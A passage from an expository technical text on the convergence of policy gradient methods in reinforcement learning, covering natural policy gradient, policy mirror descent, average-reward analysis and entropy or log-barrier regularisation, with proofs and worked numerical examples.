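$\lambda$ can be much smaller than $c$. Suppose that, as on the chain, an action is worse than the only other action by 0.1 for the first 1,000 updates and better by 0.5 afterwards. In one state with $\eta=1/4$, its probability under the Hadamard update falls below $10^{-44}$, whereas softmax with a step of 0.4 would leave it at about 0.014. The Hadamard update still recovers in about 230 updates, because it also multiplies the probability by a constant factor as it rises. A bound proportional to $1/\lambda$ would allow more than $10^{44}$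 updates. The theorem therefore does not give a polynomial guarantee for the chain, even though the Hadamard update lacks the feature that makes softmax slow there.

In experiments with exact gradients, the Hadamard parametrisation was the fastest of four methods on a random one-state problem with ten actions. On a random process with 50 states, it was slower than natural policy gradient, which preconditions the softmax gradient. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because $h_s$ contains the factor $d^\pi_\mu(s)$, which the natural policy gradient update does not have. This factor shortens the step in rarely visited states and is typically small when there are many states.

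## Natural policy gradient and mirror descent

The softmax gradient contains two factors, $d^\pi(s)$ and $\pi(a\mid s)$, that slow gradient ascent when they are small. The Hadamard parametrisation removes only the second. The natural policy gradient, which Sham Kakade introduced in 2001, removes both. It measures a step by how much it changes the policy, whereas ordinary gradient ascent measures a step by how much it changes the logits.

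### How the Fisher matrix cancels the small factors

The natural policy gradient multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix,

$$F(\theta)=\sum_s d^{\pi_\theta}_\rho(s)\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)^\top .$$

For a small change $v$ in the parameters, $\tfrac12v^\top Fv$ approximates the KL divergence between the old and new policies, averaged over the states that the old policy visits. The KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_ap(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$, is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The update is

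$$\theta^{+}=\theta+\eta\,F(\theta)^{\dagger}\,\nabla_\theta V^{\pi_\theta}(\rho).$$

The symbol $\dagger$ stands for a pseudoinverse. The matrix has no ordinary inverse because adding the same number to every logit in a state leaves the policy unchanged.

For a tabular softmax policy, the matrix splits into one block per state. The gradient of $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ with respect to the logits in $s$ is a vector with 1 in position $a$, minus the vector of probabilities $\pi_s$. Averaging its outer product over actions gives the block

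$$F_s=d^\pi_\rho(s)\,\big(\mathrm{diag}(\pi_s)-\pi_s\pi_s^\top\big).$$

Now multiply this block by the vector of advantages $A_s$. The advantages average to zero under the policy, so $\pi_s^\top A_s=0$ and only the diagonal part remains:

$$F_sA_s=d^\pi_\rho(s)\,\mathrm{diag}(\pi_s)\,A_s .$$

The right-hand side is $1-\gamma$ times the softmax gradient in state $s$. So $A_s/(1-\gamma)$ is the natural gradient, up to a constant that shifts all the logits in a state together and has no effect. Both small factors have gone, and the policy changes by

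$$\pi^{+}(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(\eta A^\pi(s,a)/(1-\gamma)\big)}{Z(s)},$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, this is the multiplicative weights algorithm from online learning, run separately in every state, with the current advantages as the payoffs.

In the one-state problem with rewards 1 and 0, each natural policy gradient update multiplies the odds of the better action by $e^{\eta}$. With step size $\eta = 0.4$, raising that action's probability from 0.0001 to $1/2$ takes 24 updates, compared with about 12,500 for softmax gradient ascent. Near the optimum, the gap to the optimal value shrinks by about a third per update.

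### A bound without the number of states

In 2019 Agarwal and colleagues proved that, from a uniform starting policy and with exact gradients,

$$V^\star(\rho)-V^{(T)}(\rho)\ \le\ \frac{\log|\mathcal A|}{\eta T}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2T}$$

for any step size $\eta>0$. If $\eta\ge(1-\gamma)^2\log|\mathcal A|$, at most

$$\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon}$$

updates bring the gap down to $\varepsilon$. The number of states, the number of actions and the mismatch coefficient are all absent.

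The usual analysis of such algorithms needs a concave objective. Here the performance difference lemma takes the place of concavity. It gives the gap exactly, as $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average of the current advantages over the optimal policy's actions and its visitation distribution from $\rho$, written $d^\star$ below. Taking logarithms in the update shows that

$$\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}A^{(t)}(s,a)=\log\frac{\pi^{(t+1)}(a\mid s)}{\pi^{(t)}(a\mid s)}+\log Z_t(s).$$

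Substituting this into the lemma turns the average of the log-ratio under $\pi^\star$ into a difference of two KL divergences:

$$V^\star(\rho)-V^{(t)}(\rho)=\frac1\eta\sum_sd^\star(s)\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^\star_s\|\pi^{(t)}_s\big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^\star_s\|\pi^{(t+1)}_s\big)+\log Z_t(s)\Big].$$

When we sum these equations over $t=0,\dots,T-1$, all the KL terms cancel except the first and last. The first is at most $\log|\mathcal A|$ if the initial policy is uniform. The last is nonnegative and has a minus sign, so we can drop it from the upper bound.

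The KL terms cancel because their weights $d^\star(s)$ are the same at every iteration. If the update still depended on how often the current policy visits each state, as it does in ordinary gradient ascent, the weights would change between iterations and the terms would not cancel.

The $\log Z_t$ terms remain. They are never negative, by Jensen's inequality, and the improvement in value pays for them. Applying the performance difference lemma to two successive policies, from any starting distribution $\nu$, gives

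$$V^{(t+1)}(\nu)-V^{(t)}(\nu)=\frac1\eta\sum_sd^{(t+1)}_\nu(s)\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^{(t+1)}_s\|\pi^{(t)}_s\big)+\log Z_t(s)\Big]\ \ge\ \frac{1-\gamma}{\eta}\sum_s\nu(s)\log Z_t(s).$$

The inequality follows from dropping the KL term and using $d^{(t+1)}_\nu(s)\ge(1-\gamma)\nu(s)$. With $\nu=d^\star$, it bounds the $\log Z_t$ term at each iteration by $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the rise in $V^{(t)}(d^\star)$. These rises also telescope, and their sum is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the gaps over $T$ iterations sum to at most $\log|\mathcal A|/\eta+1/(1-\gamma)^2$. Since the value never falls, the last gap is no larger than the average, which proves the theorem.

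In general online learning, the payoffs can change adversarially, and a large step size makes the $\log Z_t$ terms add a lot to the regret bound. In natural policy gradient, a large $\log Z_t$ always comes with a large improvement in the policy's value, so the step size needs no upper limit.

A bad starting policy also slows convergence only a little. With another starting policy, the average of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star_s\|\pi^{(0)}_s)$ replaces $\log|\mathcal A|$ in the bound. If the best action starts with probability 0.0001 in every state, that average is only 9.2, because the slowdown grows with the logarithm of the inverse probability. For softmax ascent, it grows with the inverse probability itself.

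### How large the improvement is

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound is 2,000 updates for a process of any size. For projected gradient ascent on ten states and two actions with a uniform $\mu$, the bounds were $1.2\times10^{13}$ using gradient domination and $3\times10^{10}$ using hidden convexity. These are all upper bounds, so their ratios do not measure how much faster one algorithm runs than another.

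The two methods can be compared on the problem of staying in a rewarding state or leaving it. At $\gamma=0.99$, starting from a probability of $1/2$ for each action, the natural gradient with $\eta=(1-\gamma)^2\log2$ comes within 1% of the best value after about 115 updates, against a bound of 20,000. Projected ascent with its prescribed step takes about 350,000 updates from the same start, against a bound of $1.3\times10^{14}$. The natural gradient is far faster here, but by a much smaller factor than the ratio of the two bounds.

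The bound also covers the chain on which softmax ascent takes doubly exponential time. The chain's rewards range from $-1$ to 1, and rescaling them to lie between 0 and 1 halves every gap. So at $\gamma=0.99$, the natural gradient brings the average gap in the original rewards down to 0.07 within about 570,000 updates, regardless of the number of states.

On the chain with vanishing gradients, where the mismatch coefficient is infinite, the bound for $H=20$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ is 8,820 updates. The update uses exact advantages in states that the starting policy almost never reaches. An agent that learned only from sampled episodes would have no way to estimate them, so this result does not solve the exploration problem.

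### Other distances

Nothing in the proof depends heavily on the KL divergence, and replacing it gives a whole family of algorithms called policy mirror descent. Choose a strictly convex function $h$ on probability distributions. Its Bregman divergence,

$$B(p,q)=h(p)-h(q)-\nabla h(q)^\top(p-q),$$

is the amount by which $h(p)$ exceeds the tangent to $h$ at $q$. In every state, the update solves

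$$\pi^{(k+1)}_s=\arg\max_{p}\Big\{\eta_k\sum_ap(a)\,Q^{(k)}(s,a)-B\big(p,\pi^{(k)}_s\big)\Big\}.$$

Each mirror descent update increases the expected Q value while penalising distance from the current policy. If the penalty were always measured from the same reference policy, it would change which policy is optimal. Resetting the reference from time to time avoids this, and mirror descent resets it at every update. The step size $\eta_k$ multiplies $Q$ directly here, so it corresponds to $\eta/(1-\gamma)$ in the earlier formulas.

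With $h(p)=\sum_ap(a)\log p(a)$, the Bregman divergence is the KL divergence and the update is the natural policy gradient. With $h(p)=\tfrac12\|p\|^2$, the divergence is half the squared Euclidean distance, and the update, called projected Q-ascent, adds $\eta_kQ^{(k)}(s,\cdot)$ to the probabilities and projects the result onto the simplex. Projected gradient ascent is the same except that it also multiplies $Q^{(k)}(s,\cdot)$ by $d^\pi_\mu(s)/(1-\gamma)$.

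With one state, rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, a uniform starting policy and a step size of 1, the KL update moves to probabilities $(0.43,\,0.39,\,0.18)$. The Euclidean update moves to $(0.55,\,0.45,\,0)$, dropping the worst action in one step. An update based on KL can never make a probability exactly zero.

Xiao (2022), in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the dimension-free bound to this family. With any constant step, the gap after $k$ updates is at most

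$$\frac{1}{k+1}\Big(\frac{B_0}{\eta(1-\gamma)}+\frac1{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big),$$

where $B_0$ is the divergence from the starting policy to the optimal one, averaged over $d^\star$. In place of the algebra of logarithms, the proof uses an inequality that holds for every distribution $p$:

$$\eta\sum_a\big(\pi^{(k+1)}(a\mid s)-p(a)\big)Q^{(k)}(s,a)\ \ge\ B\big(p,\pi^{(k+1)}_s\big)-B\big(p,\pi^{(k)}_s\big).$$

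Setting $p=\pi^\star_s$ produces the telescoping terms. Xiao attributes the speed to removing the visitation weights and concludes that the choice between KL and Euclidean distance matters little for these bounds.

### Linear convergence without regularisation

A bound proportional to $1/k$ still shrinks slowly compared with the error of value iteration, which falls by a factor of $\gamma$ per sweep. Xiao showed that mirror descent also converges exponentially fast (called linear convergence in optimisation), without entropy or other regularisation, if the step sizes grow geometrically, for example $\eta_{k+1}=\eta_k/\gamma$.

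Let $\delta_k$ be the gap under $\rho$, let $B_k$ be the average divergence to the optimal policy after $k$ updates, and let $M=D/(1-\gamma)$, where $D$ is the mismatch coefficient with $\mu=\rho$. Each update satisfies

$$M(\delta_{k+1}-\delta_k)+\delta_k\ \le\ \frac{B_k-B_{k+1}}{(1-\gamma)\,\eta_k}.$$

If the step were infinite, the right-hand side would vanish and the gap would shrink by the factor $1-1/M$. With finite steps some divergence is left over, but growing steps give it less and less weight, so it shrinks at the same rate as the gap. The result is

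$$\delta_k\le\Big(1-\frac1M\Big)^k\Big(\delta_0+\frac{B_0}{\eta_0\gamma}\Big).$$

For the ten-state problem, $M$ is at most 100, and about 530 updates guarantee a gap of 0.1. If the step size grows by a factor of $1/\gamma$ per update, the last is about $10^{24}$ times the first. A growth factor of $M/(M-1)$, or about 1% per update, would give the same guarantee with a last step size only about 200 times the first, but it requires an estimate of $M$.

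This bound again contains the mismatch coefficient, which disappears only when $\rho$ is the stationary distribution of the optimal policy, the long-run share of time that policy spends in each state. The gap then shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ per update, but the guarantee covers only the states that the optimal policy keeps visiting.

Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini (2023), in *Optimal Convergence Rate for Exact Policy Mirror Descent*, obtained the factor $\gamma$ in every state by letting the step depend on the current policy. Call a distribution greedy if it puts all its probability on actions with the highest current Q value. Their rule requires, in every state,

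$$\eta_k\ \ge\ \frac{1}{c_k}\,B\big(\text{greedy},\pi^{(k)}_s\big),\qquad c_k=\gamma^{2(k+1)}c_0 ,$$

for some constant $c_0>0$, using the greedy distribution closest to the current policy. For KL, the divergence is $-\log$ of the probability that the policy already gives to greedy actions. The step must therefore be long when a greedy action is improbable and can be short when the policy already favours it.

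Their proof does without the performance difference lemma. Let $g_k$ be the largest gap in any state. It combines three facts:

- Values never fall, so neither do Q values, and the new policy's average of the old Q values in state $s$ is at most $V^{(k+1)}(s)$.
- The old Q values are at most $\gamma g_k$ below the optimal ones, so the optimal policy's average of them is at least $V^\star(s)-\gamma g_k$.
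- The step rule puts the new policy's average within $c_k$ of the highest old Q value, and so no more than $c_k$ below the optimal policy's average.

Together these give $g_{k+1}\le\gamma g_k+c_k$, and hence

$$g_k\le\gamma^k\Big(g_0+\frac{c_0}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $c_0=0.1$, this takes 45 updates for a process of any size.

### Policy iteration and the speed limit

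As the step tends to infinity, the penalty on distance becomes negligible and the update chooses a greedy action in every state. This is policy iteration, a classical algorithm that evaluates the current policy exactly and then acts greedily on the result. The same calculation with $c_k=0$ gives policy iteration a bound of 44 updates, which mirror descent with adaptive steps almost matches. The proofs of linear convergence work by driving mirror descent towards policy iteration.

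Johnson and colleagues also proved that the factor $\gamma$ is the best possible early in a run. For every $n$ there are processes with $2n+1$ states and a starting policy such that, whatever the step sizes,

$$g_k\ge\tfrac12\gamma^kg_0\quad\text{for all }k<n.$$

The bound applies to any algorithm that raises the probability of the currently greedy action at each update, including policy iteration and ordinary policy gradient. It cannot hold for all $k$, because policy iteration reaches an optimal policy after finitely many updates.

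A row of states illustrates the limit. In state $i$ the agent can stop and collect $f_i\gamma^i$, or move on to state $i-1$. Moving on from state 1 earns $\gamma$. Let $f_i$ increase slowly with $i$ from 0.50 to 0.55, and start with a policy that almost always stops. Moving on is optimal in every state and is worth $\gamma^i$ from state $i$. But while the policy still stops in state $i-1$, moving on from state $i$ is worth only $f_{i-1}\gamma^i$, slightly less than stopping. The policy can therefore switch in each state only after it has switched in the one before, so whatever the step size, $k$ updates correct at most $k$ states, and the gap in state $k+1$ is still at least $0.45\gamma^{k+1}$.

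Johnson and colleagues also prove a lower bound on step sizes for the natural policy gradient with $\gamma>0.2$. On one family of processes, any run that keeps to the $\gamma^k$ rate must take a step of at least $\mathrm{KL}(\text{greedy}\,\|\,\pi^{(k)}_s)/(2\gamma^k)$ at $n$ different updates, for $n$ different states. They conclude that adaptive steps are necessary, but the theorem only bounds the step sizes from below, and a schedule fixed in advance can satisfy that bound. From a uniform start, the KL divergence to a greedy policy is at most $\log|\mathcal A|$ plus $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the sum of the earlier steps, so one can compute sufficiently long steps before the run begins. In the example with 45 updates, however, the last of these steps would exceed $10^{180}$, whereas adaptive steps achieve the same rate with numbers a computer can store.

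### Whether the policy itself converges

These theorems concern values. When a state has several optimal actions, convergence of the value does not by itself stop the policy from drifting among them forever. Li and Wei (2026), in *On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods*, proved that the policy converges to a single optimal policy for any constant step size and any divergence built from a function of the form $h(p)=\sum_a\psi(p(a))$, under standard conditions on $\psi$.

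Li and Wei's criterion for policy convergence is that the gaps $g_k$ have a finite sum. Under the natural policy gradient, if $a$ and $b$ are both optimal in $s$, each update multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $\exp\big(\eta(Q^{(k)}(s,a)-Q^{(k)}(s,b))\big)$. Both Q values are at most $\gamma g_k$ below their shared optimal value, so the logarithm of the ratio changes by at most $\eta\gamma g_k$, and the ratio converges if the gaps have a finite sum. The $1/k$ bound on the gaps is not enough, because the sum of $1/k$ diverges, so Li and Wei first had to prove faster convergence late in the run.

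How fast the policy converges depends on the slope $\psi'$. Each update adds $\eta Q^{(k)}(s,a)$ to $\psi'(\pi(a\mid s))$, apart from an adjustment that keeps the probabilities valid. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest difference, over all states, between the optimal value and the Q value of the best suboptimal action. Late in the run, the difference in slope between optimal and suboptimal actions grows by about $\eta\Delta$ or more per update. If $\psi'$ is bounded on $[0,1]$, this difference is bounded too, so the suboptimal actions must reach probability zero after finitely many updates. If $\psi'$ tends to $-\infty$ at zero, their probabilities never reach zero.

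| Function $\psi(x)$ | Late behaviour with a constant step $\eta$ |
|---|---|
| $\tfrac12x^2$ (projected Q-ascent) | Reaches an optimal policy after finitely many updates and stays there |
| $x\log x-x$ (natural policy gradient) | Gap shrinks roughly like $e^{-\eta\Delta k}$ |
| $-2\sqrt x$ (a Tsallis entropy) | Gap shrinks like $1/k^2$ |
| $-\sqrt{1-x^2}$ (Hellinger) | Stops after finitely many updates if every state has several optimal actions; otherwise the gap shrinks like $1/k^2$ |
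| $x\log x+(1-x)\log(1-x)$ (Fermi–Dirac) | Gap shrinks exponentially, at a rate between $\tfrac12\eta\Delta$ and $\eta\Delta$ |

The Hellinger mirror map has infinite slope at 1 and finite slope at 0, so its convergence depends on how many actions are optimal in a state. If only one is, its probability must reach 1, which takes infinitely many steps. When several actions are optimal, none of them has to reach probability 1, so the policy can become optimal in finitely many steps.

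For projected Q-ascent, Li and Wei bound the number of updates before the policy stops changing by

$$\left\lceil\frac4\Delta\Big(\frac{3}{\eta(1-\gamma)}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big)\right\rceil+\left\lceil\frac{4}{\eta\Delta}\right\rceil .$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, $\Delta=0.1$ and $\eta=1$ this is 5,240, while the best earlier bound gives about 24,200. The factor $1/\Delta$ is unavoidable with a constant step. In a one-state problem with two actions whose rewards differ by $\Delta$, each update shifts probability $\eta\Delta/2$ to the better action, so the algorithm needs $1/(\eta\Delta)$ updates to get from a uniform start to the optimal policy.

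### Average reward

Some control problems, such as scheduling or queueing, run indefinitely and have no natural discount factor. The objective is then the long-run average reward per step. One can approximate it by $(1-\gamma)V$ with $\gamma$ close to 1, but the discounted bounds become vacuous as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Multiplying $2/((1-\gamma)^2T)$ by $1-\gamma$ gives $2/((1-\gamma)T)$, which goes to infinity for any fixed $T$.

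Arda and Eryilmaz (2026), in *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs*, analyse the long-run average reward directly. Their Q function is the total expected reward in excess of the policy's average, and the mirror descent update keeps its form. The difficulty is the mismatch between how often the optimal policy and the current policy visit each state. Starting the agent from a wide range of states no longer helps, because the long-run average does not depend on where the agent starts.

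The analysis assumes instead that every policy induces an irreducible, aperiodic Markov chain. The ratio of the optimal policy's stationary distribution to the current policy's then stays below some constant $\bar\chi$. If each step size is at least $\bar\chi/(\bar\chi-1)$ times the previous one, the optimality gap shrinks by the factor $1-1/\bar\chi$ per update. Doubling the step size at each update gives the same rate without needing to know $\bar\chi$, provided $\bar\chi\ge2$. The rate is sharp in the worst case, since for any $\bar\chi>1$ and any number of updates $T$, some process and starting policy keep the gap above $\tfrac12(1-1/\bar\chi)^t$ times its initial size for all $t\le T$, whatever the step sizes.

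Typical runs converge faster because the ratio of visits approaches 1 as the policy approaches an optimal one. If the policy converges and the steps grow faster than geometrically, the gap eventually shrinks faster than any exponential. Arda and Eryilmaz ran 80 trials on each of four kinds of process: random ones, a queue, a grid world and a car-rental problem. Within 20 to 40 updates, the median ratio fell to between a tenth and a thousandth of $\bar\chi$.

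### What each update costs

The number of updates doesn't account for the work each one takes. Mirror descent needs the Q value of every action in every state under the current policy. With known transition probabilities, that means solving a system of linear equations, one per state, at each update, whereas a sweep of value iteration applies the transition probabilities only once. So 45 updates of mirror descent don't necessarily take less computation than the 72 sweeps that value iteration needs for the same accuracy.

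When the Q values contain errors, the gap stops shrinking at a floor. If every error is at most $\varepsilon_Q$, Xiao's bound on the floor is $4D\varepsilon_Q/(1-\gamma)^2$. In the ten-state problem this is up to $4{,}000\,\varepsilon_Q$, so guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 requires Q values accurate to $2.5\times10^{-5}$ on a scale from 0 to 10. The adaptive steps of Johnson and colleagues remove $D$ and relax the requirement to $2.5\times10^{-4}$. Long steps do not raise the floor, because the step size controls only how strongly the policy favours the actions with the highest estimated Q values. When the estimates are noisy because they come from few samples, long steps can make the policy favour those actions too strongly too early.

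Accurate Q values are expensive to estimate. Suppose that a simulator can generate the next state for any state and action, a set-up known as a generative model. Up to logarithmic factors, Johnson and colleagues' method then needs on the order of

$$\frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{(1-\gamma)^8\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, against a lower bound for any algorithm with $(1-\gamma)^3$ in place of $(1-\gamma)^8$. At $\gamma=0.9$ the two differ by a factor of $10^5$. Some methods based on value iteration already match the lower bound. Jia and Lan (2026), in *Value Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning*, match it with a hybrid that takes a mirror descent step on the policy but updates a running estimate of the values, without evaluating each new policy from scratch. It also keeps the policy within a bounded divergence of the optimal one, so optimal actions keep some probability if training continues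 later. Their result suggests that repeated policy evaluation, rather than the mirror descent step, accounts for much of the extra cost.

For average reward, Arda and Eryilmaz settle the price of a single evaluation. If $t_{\mathrm{mix}}$ is the number of steps the process takes to forget its starting state, estimating every Q value to within $\varepsilon_Q$ takes, for each state, on the order of

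$$\Big(\frac{t_{\mathrm{mix}}}{\varepsilon_Q}\Big)^2\big(t_{\mathrm{mix}}+|\mathcal A|\big)$$

samples, and no method can do better by more than logarithmic factors. Their estimator saves samples by simulating long runs only once per state and then drawing single transitions for each action.

The remaining cost is the matrix inverse. The tabular softmax update avoids it because the inverse has a closed form. A neural network with a million parameters has a Fisher matrix with $10^{12}$ entries, which is impractical to store, let alone invert. Agarwal and colleagues use an equivalent least-squares problem: find the vector $w$ that minimises the average of

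$$\big(w^\top\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-A^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\big)^2$$

over the states and actions that the policy produces. Setting the derivative to zero gives $Fw=(1-\gamma)\nabla_\theta V$, so $w/(1-\gamma)$ is the natural gradient, and stochastic gradient descent can approximate it without ever forming the matrix. With one logit per state and action, the fit is exact. When states share parameters, as in log-linear policies, whose logits are linear in given features, the fit usually leaves an error, and the dimension-free bound no longer applies as it stands.

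## What regularisation changes and what it costs

Natural policy gradient avoids the slow convergence of softmax policy gradient by changing the update. Regularisation keeps the same update but adds a term to the objective that penalises nearly deterministic policies. The best logits are then finite and every action keeps some probability, but the best policy for the new objective is no longer the best policy for the original one.

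Two regularisers account for most of the theory. Entropy regularisation adds the policy's discounted entropy, multiplied by a strength $\tau$:

$$V_\tau^{\pi}(\rho)=V^\pi(\rho)+\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^\pi_\rho(s)\Big(-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big).$$

The log barrier adds the average log-probability over all states and actions:

$$L_\tau(\theta)=V^{\pi_\theta}(\mu)+\frac{\tau}{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}\sum_{s,a}\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

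The entropy of a state's action probabilities always lies between 0 and $\log|\mathcal A|$. The log barrier falls to $-\infty$ as any probability approaches zero, so it penalises small probabilities much more heavily than entropy does.

### Two regularisers on one sigmoid

The one-state problem with rewards 1 and 0 shows the difference. Let $z$ again be the better action's logit, with the other logit held at zero, and let $p$ be the better action's probability. The slope of the objective in $z$ is

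- $p(1-p)$ without regularisation,
- $p(1-p)(1-\tau z)$ with entropy,
- $p(1-p)+\tau(\tfrac12-p)$ with the log barrier.

The table compares them at $\tau=0.1$ for gradient ascent with very small steps, starting from $z=-10$, where $p=4.5\times10^{-5}$.

| Objective | Slope at the start | Time to reach $p=1/2$ | Best $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularised | $4.5\times10^{-5}$ | 22,000 | 1, at infinite $z$ |
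| Entropy | $9.1\times10^{-5}$ | 11,600 | 0.99995, at $z=10$ |
| Log barrier | 0.05 | 150 | 0.95, at $z=3$ |

Entropy barely helps the policy leave the bad corner. Its slope contains the same small factor $p(1-p)$ as the reward's slope, so it multiplies the speed by only about $1+\tau\log(1/p)$. The barrier's slope has no such factor, so it pushes the policy out quickly. But the barrier also moves the optimum further, and its best policy loses 0.05 of reward, compared with 0.00005 for the entropy-regularised one.

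Neither regulariser makes this objective concave at such a strength. With the barrier, the second derivative in $z$ is $p(1-p)(1-2p-\tau)$, which is positive wherever $p<(1-\tau)/2$. The objective becomes concave at $\tau=1$, but the policy that maximises it then chooses the better action only 71% of the time. With entropy, no $\tau$ makes the objective concave, because the regularised value is bounded and a bounded function of unrestricted logits can be concave only if it is constant. The exception that Cen and Chi allow for an unreasonably large $\tau$ can therefore apply only in other coordinates, such as the action probabilities.

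### A polynomial bound from the log barrier

In 2019 Agarwal and colleagues proved that nearly stationary points of the log-barrier objective are nearly optimal for the original one. If the gradient of $L_\tau$ has length at most $\tau/(2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|)$, then

$$V^\star(\rho)-V^{\pi_\theta}(\rho)\le\frac{2\tau D}{1-\gamma},$$

where $D$ is the distribution mismatch coefficient. The proof reads two facts off one entry of the gradient,

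$$\frac{\partial L_\tau}{\partial\theta_{s,a}}=\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;A^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\;d^{\pi_\theta}_\mu(s)}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\tau}{|\mathcal S|}\Big(\frac1{|\mathcal A|}-\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\Big).$$

If an action has a non-negative advantage, the advantage term in its gradient entry is also non-negative, so the barrier term cannot exceed $\tau/(2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|)$. The action's probability must therefore be at least $1/(2|\mathcal A|)$. Since the factor $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is bounded below, a small gradient entry implies a small advantage, and rearranging gives $A^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\le2\tau/(|\mathcal S|\mu(s))$. The performance difference lemma then gives the bound on the gap.

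So the barrier restores the link between a small gradient and a small gap that softmax breaks. Choosing $\tau=\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/(2D)$ and a step of one over the smoothness constant, Agarwal and colleagues showed that at least one of the first $T$ policies is within $\varepsilon$ of the best value whenever

$$T\ge\frac{320\,|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|^2D^2}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2}.$$

Every quantity in the bound is known or easy to bound in advance, unlike the constant $c$ for unregularised softmax. The bound therefore stays polynomial even on the chain where unregularised softmax gradient ascent takes exponentially long.

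For ten states, two actions, $\gamma=0.9$, a uniform $\mu$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the log-barrier bound is $1.3\times10^{15}$ updates with $\tau=5\times10^{-4}$, about a hundred times the corresponding bound for projected gradient ascent. The guarantee covers only the best policy found during the run, not the last one. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* describes the log barrier as unstable in practice, and practitioners mostly use entropy instead.

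### Linear convergence with entropy

With one state, the entropy-regularised optimum is the softmax of $r/\tau$, so the best logits are the rewards divided by $\tau$. Mei and colleagues track the vector $\zeta_t$, which is $\tau\theta_t-r$ with its mean subtracted and equals zero at the optimum. They prove that

$$\|\zeta_{t+1}\|\le\Big(1-\tau\eta\min_a\pi_{\theta_t}(a)\Big)\|\zeta_t\|$$

for steps up to $1/\tau$. Without regularisation, the smallest probability must go to zero as the policy approaches the optimum. With it, every probability tends to a positive limit, so the smallest one stays above some constant $c>0$ throughout the run and the error shrinks exponentially.

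With many states, the proof uses the earlier result that entropy regularisation raises the objective's Łojasiewicz degree to $1/2$, and the regularised gap again shrinks exponentially.

The guaranteed exponential rate can be very slow because it contains $c^2$. In the problem with rewards 1 and 0 at $\tau=0.1$, $c$ cannot exceed $4.5\times10^{-5}$, the worse action's probability at the optimum. With the theorem's step size, the guaranteed reduction in the regularised gap is then at most one part in 40 billion per update. By direct calculation, the true rate near the optimum is about two parts in a million. This rate is proportional to $\tau e^{-1/\tau}$, so halving $\tau$ makes it some 40,000 times slower. The exponential phase starts only once the regularised gap has fallen to a few millionths. Before that, progress resembles the $1/t$ rate of ordinary softmax ascent.

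*Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) points out that the theory does not rule out $c$ depending exponentially on the number of states, the number of actions, the horizon and $1/\tau$. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* reports that nobody has yet proved a polynomial bound for plain softmax policy gradient with entropy regularisation.

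### Continuous states and actions

In 2026, Chen and colleagues extended the exponential rate to continuous state and action spaces. Their policies have density proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top g(s,a))$ relative to a fixed reference distribution over actions, where $g$ is a given vector of features. The regulariser is the KL divergence from that reference. They follow the exact gradient with infinitesimally small steps and assume that the features can represent the regularised Q function of every policy, up to a constant in each state.

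The smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, averaged over the states that the policy visits, now plays the role of the smallest action probability. To keep it away from zero, Chen and colleagues show that the parameters stay in a bounded region. The regularised objective never worsens and rewards are bounded, so the KL term stays bounded during the run. If the KL term tends to infinity whenever the parameters do, then the parameters must also stay bounded.

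That condition holds if, for every direction $u$, the actions that maximise $u^\top g(s,a)$ have probability zero under the reference. Trigonometric features satisfy this, but piecewise-linear "hat" functions on $[0,1]$ with nodes at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 do not. With these functions, scaling up the parameters $(-1,1,1,-1)$ concentrates the policy on the middle third of the interval. The KL divergence then approaches $\log 3$ without exceeding it, so it does not stop the parameters from growing. The argument also fails for finitely many actions, because the KL divergence from a reference that gives every action positive probability is bounded. The tabular and continuous proofs therefore cover different cases.

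### Entropy with natural gradients

The natural policy gradient removes the small probability from the rate. With entropy and softmax policies, its update is

$$\pi^{+}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi(a\mid s)^{\,1-\frac{\eta\tau}{1-\gamma}}\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta\,Q^\pi_\tau(s,a)}{1-\gamma}\Big),$$

where $Q_\tau^\pi$ is the Q function with later entropy bonuses included. The exponent on $\pi(a\mid s)$ is below 1, which flattens the old policy slightly at every update. Cen and colleagues prove that for any step up to $(1-\gamma)/\tau$, the largest error in $Q_\tau$ after $t+1$ updates is at most

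$$C_1\,\gamma\,(1-\eta\tau)^t,$$

where $C_1$ depends only on how far the starting policy is from the regularised optimum. No mismatch coefficient and no smallest probability slow the rate.

At the largest permitted step, the old policy drops out of the formula, leaving $\pi^+\propto\exp(Q_\tau^\pi/\tau)$. This is soft policy iteration, a smoothed version of acting greedily, and its error shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ per update whatever the value of $\tau$. In a one-state problem it reaches the regularised optimum in one update. Close to the optimum, the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each update.

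### The bias

All these rates measure distance to the regularised optimum $\pi_\tau^\star$. How much reward that policy gives up follows from three inequalities:

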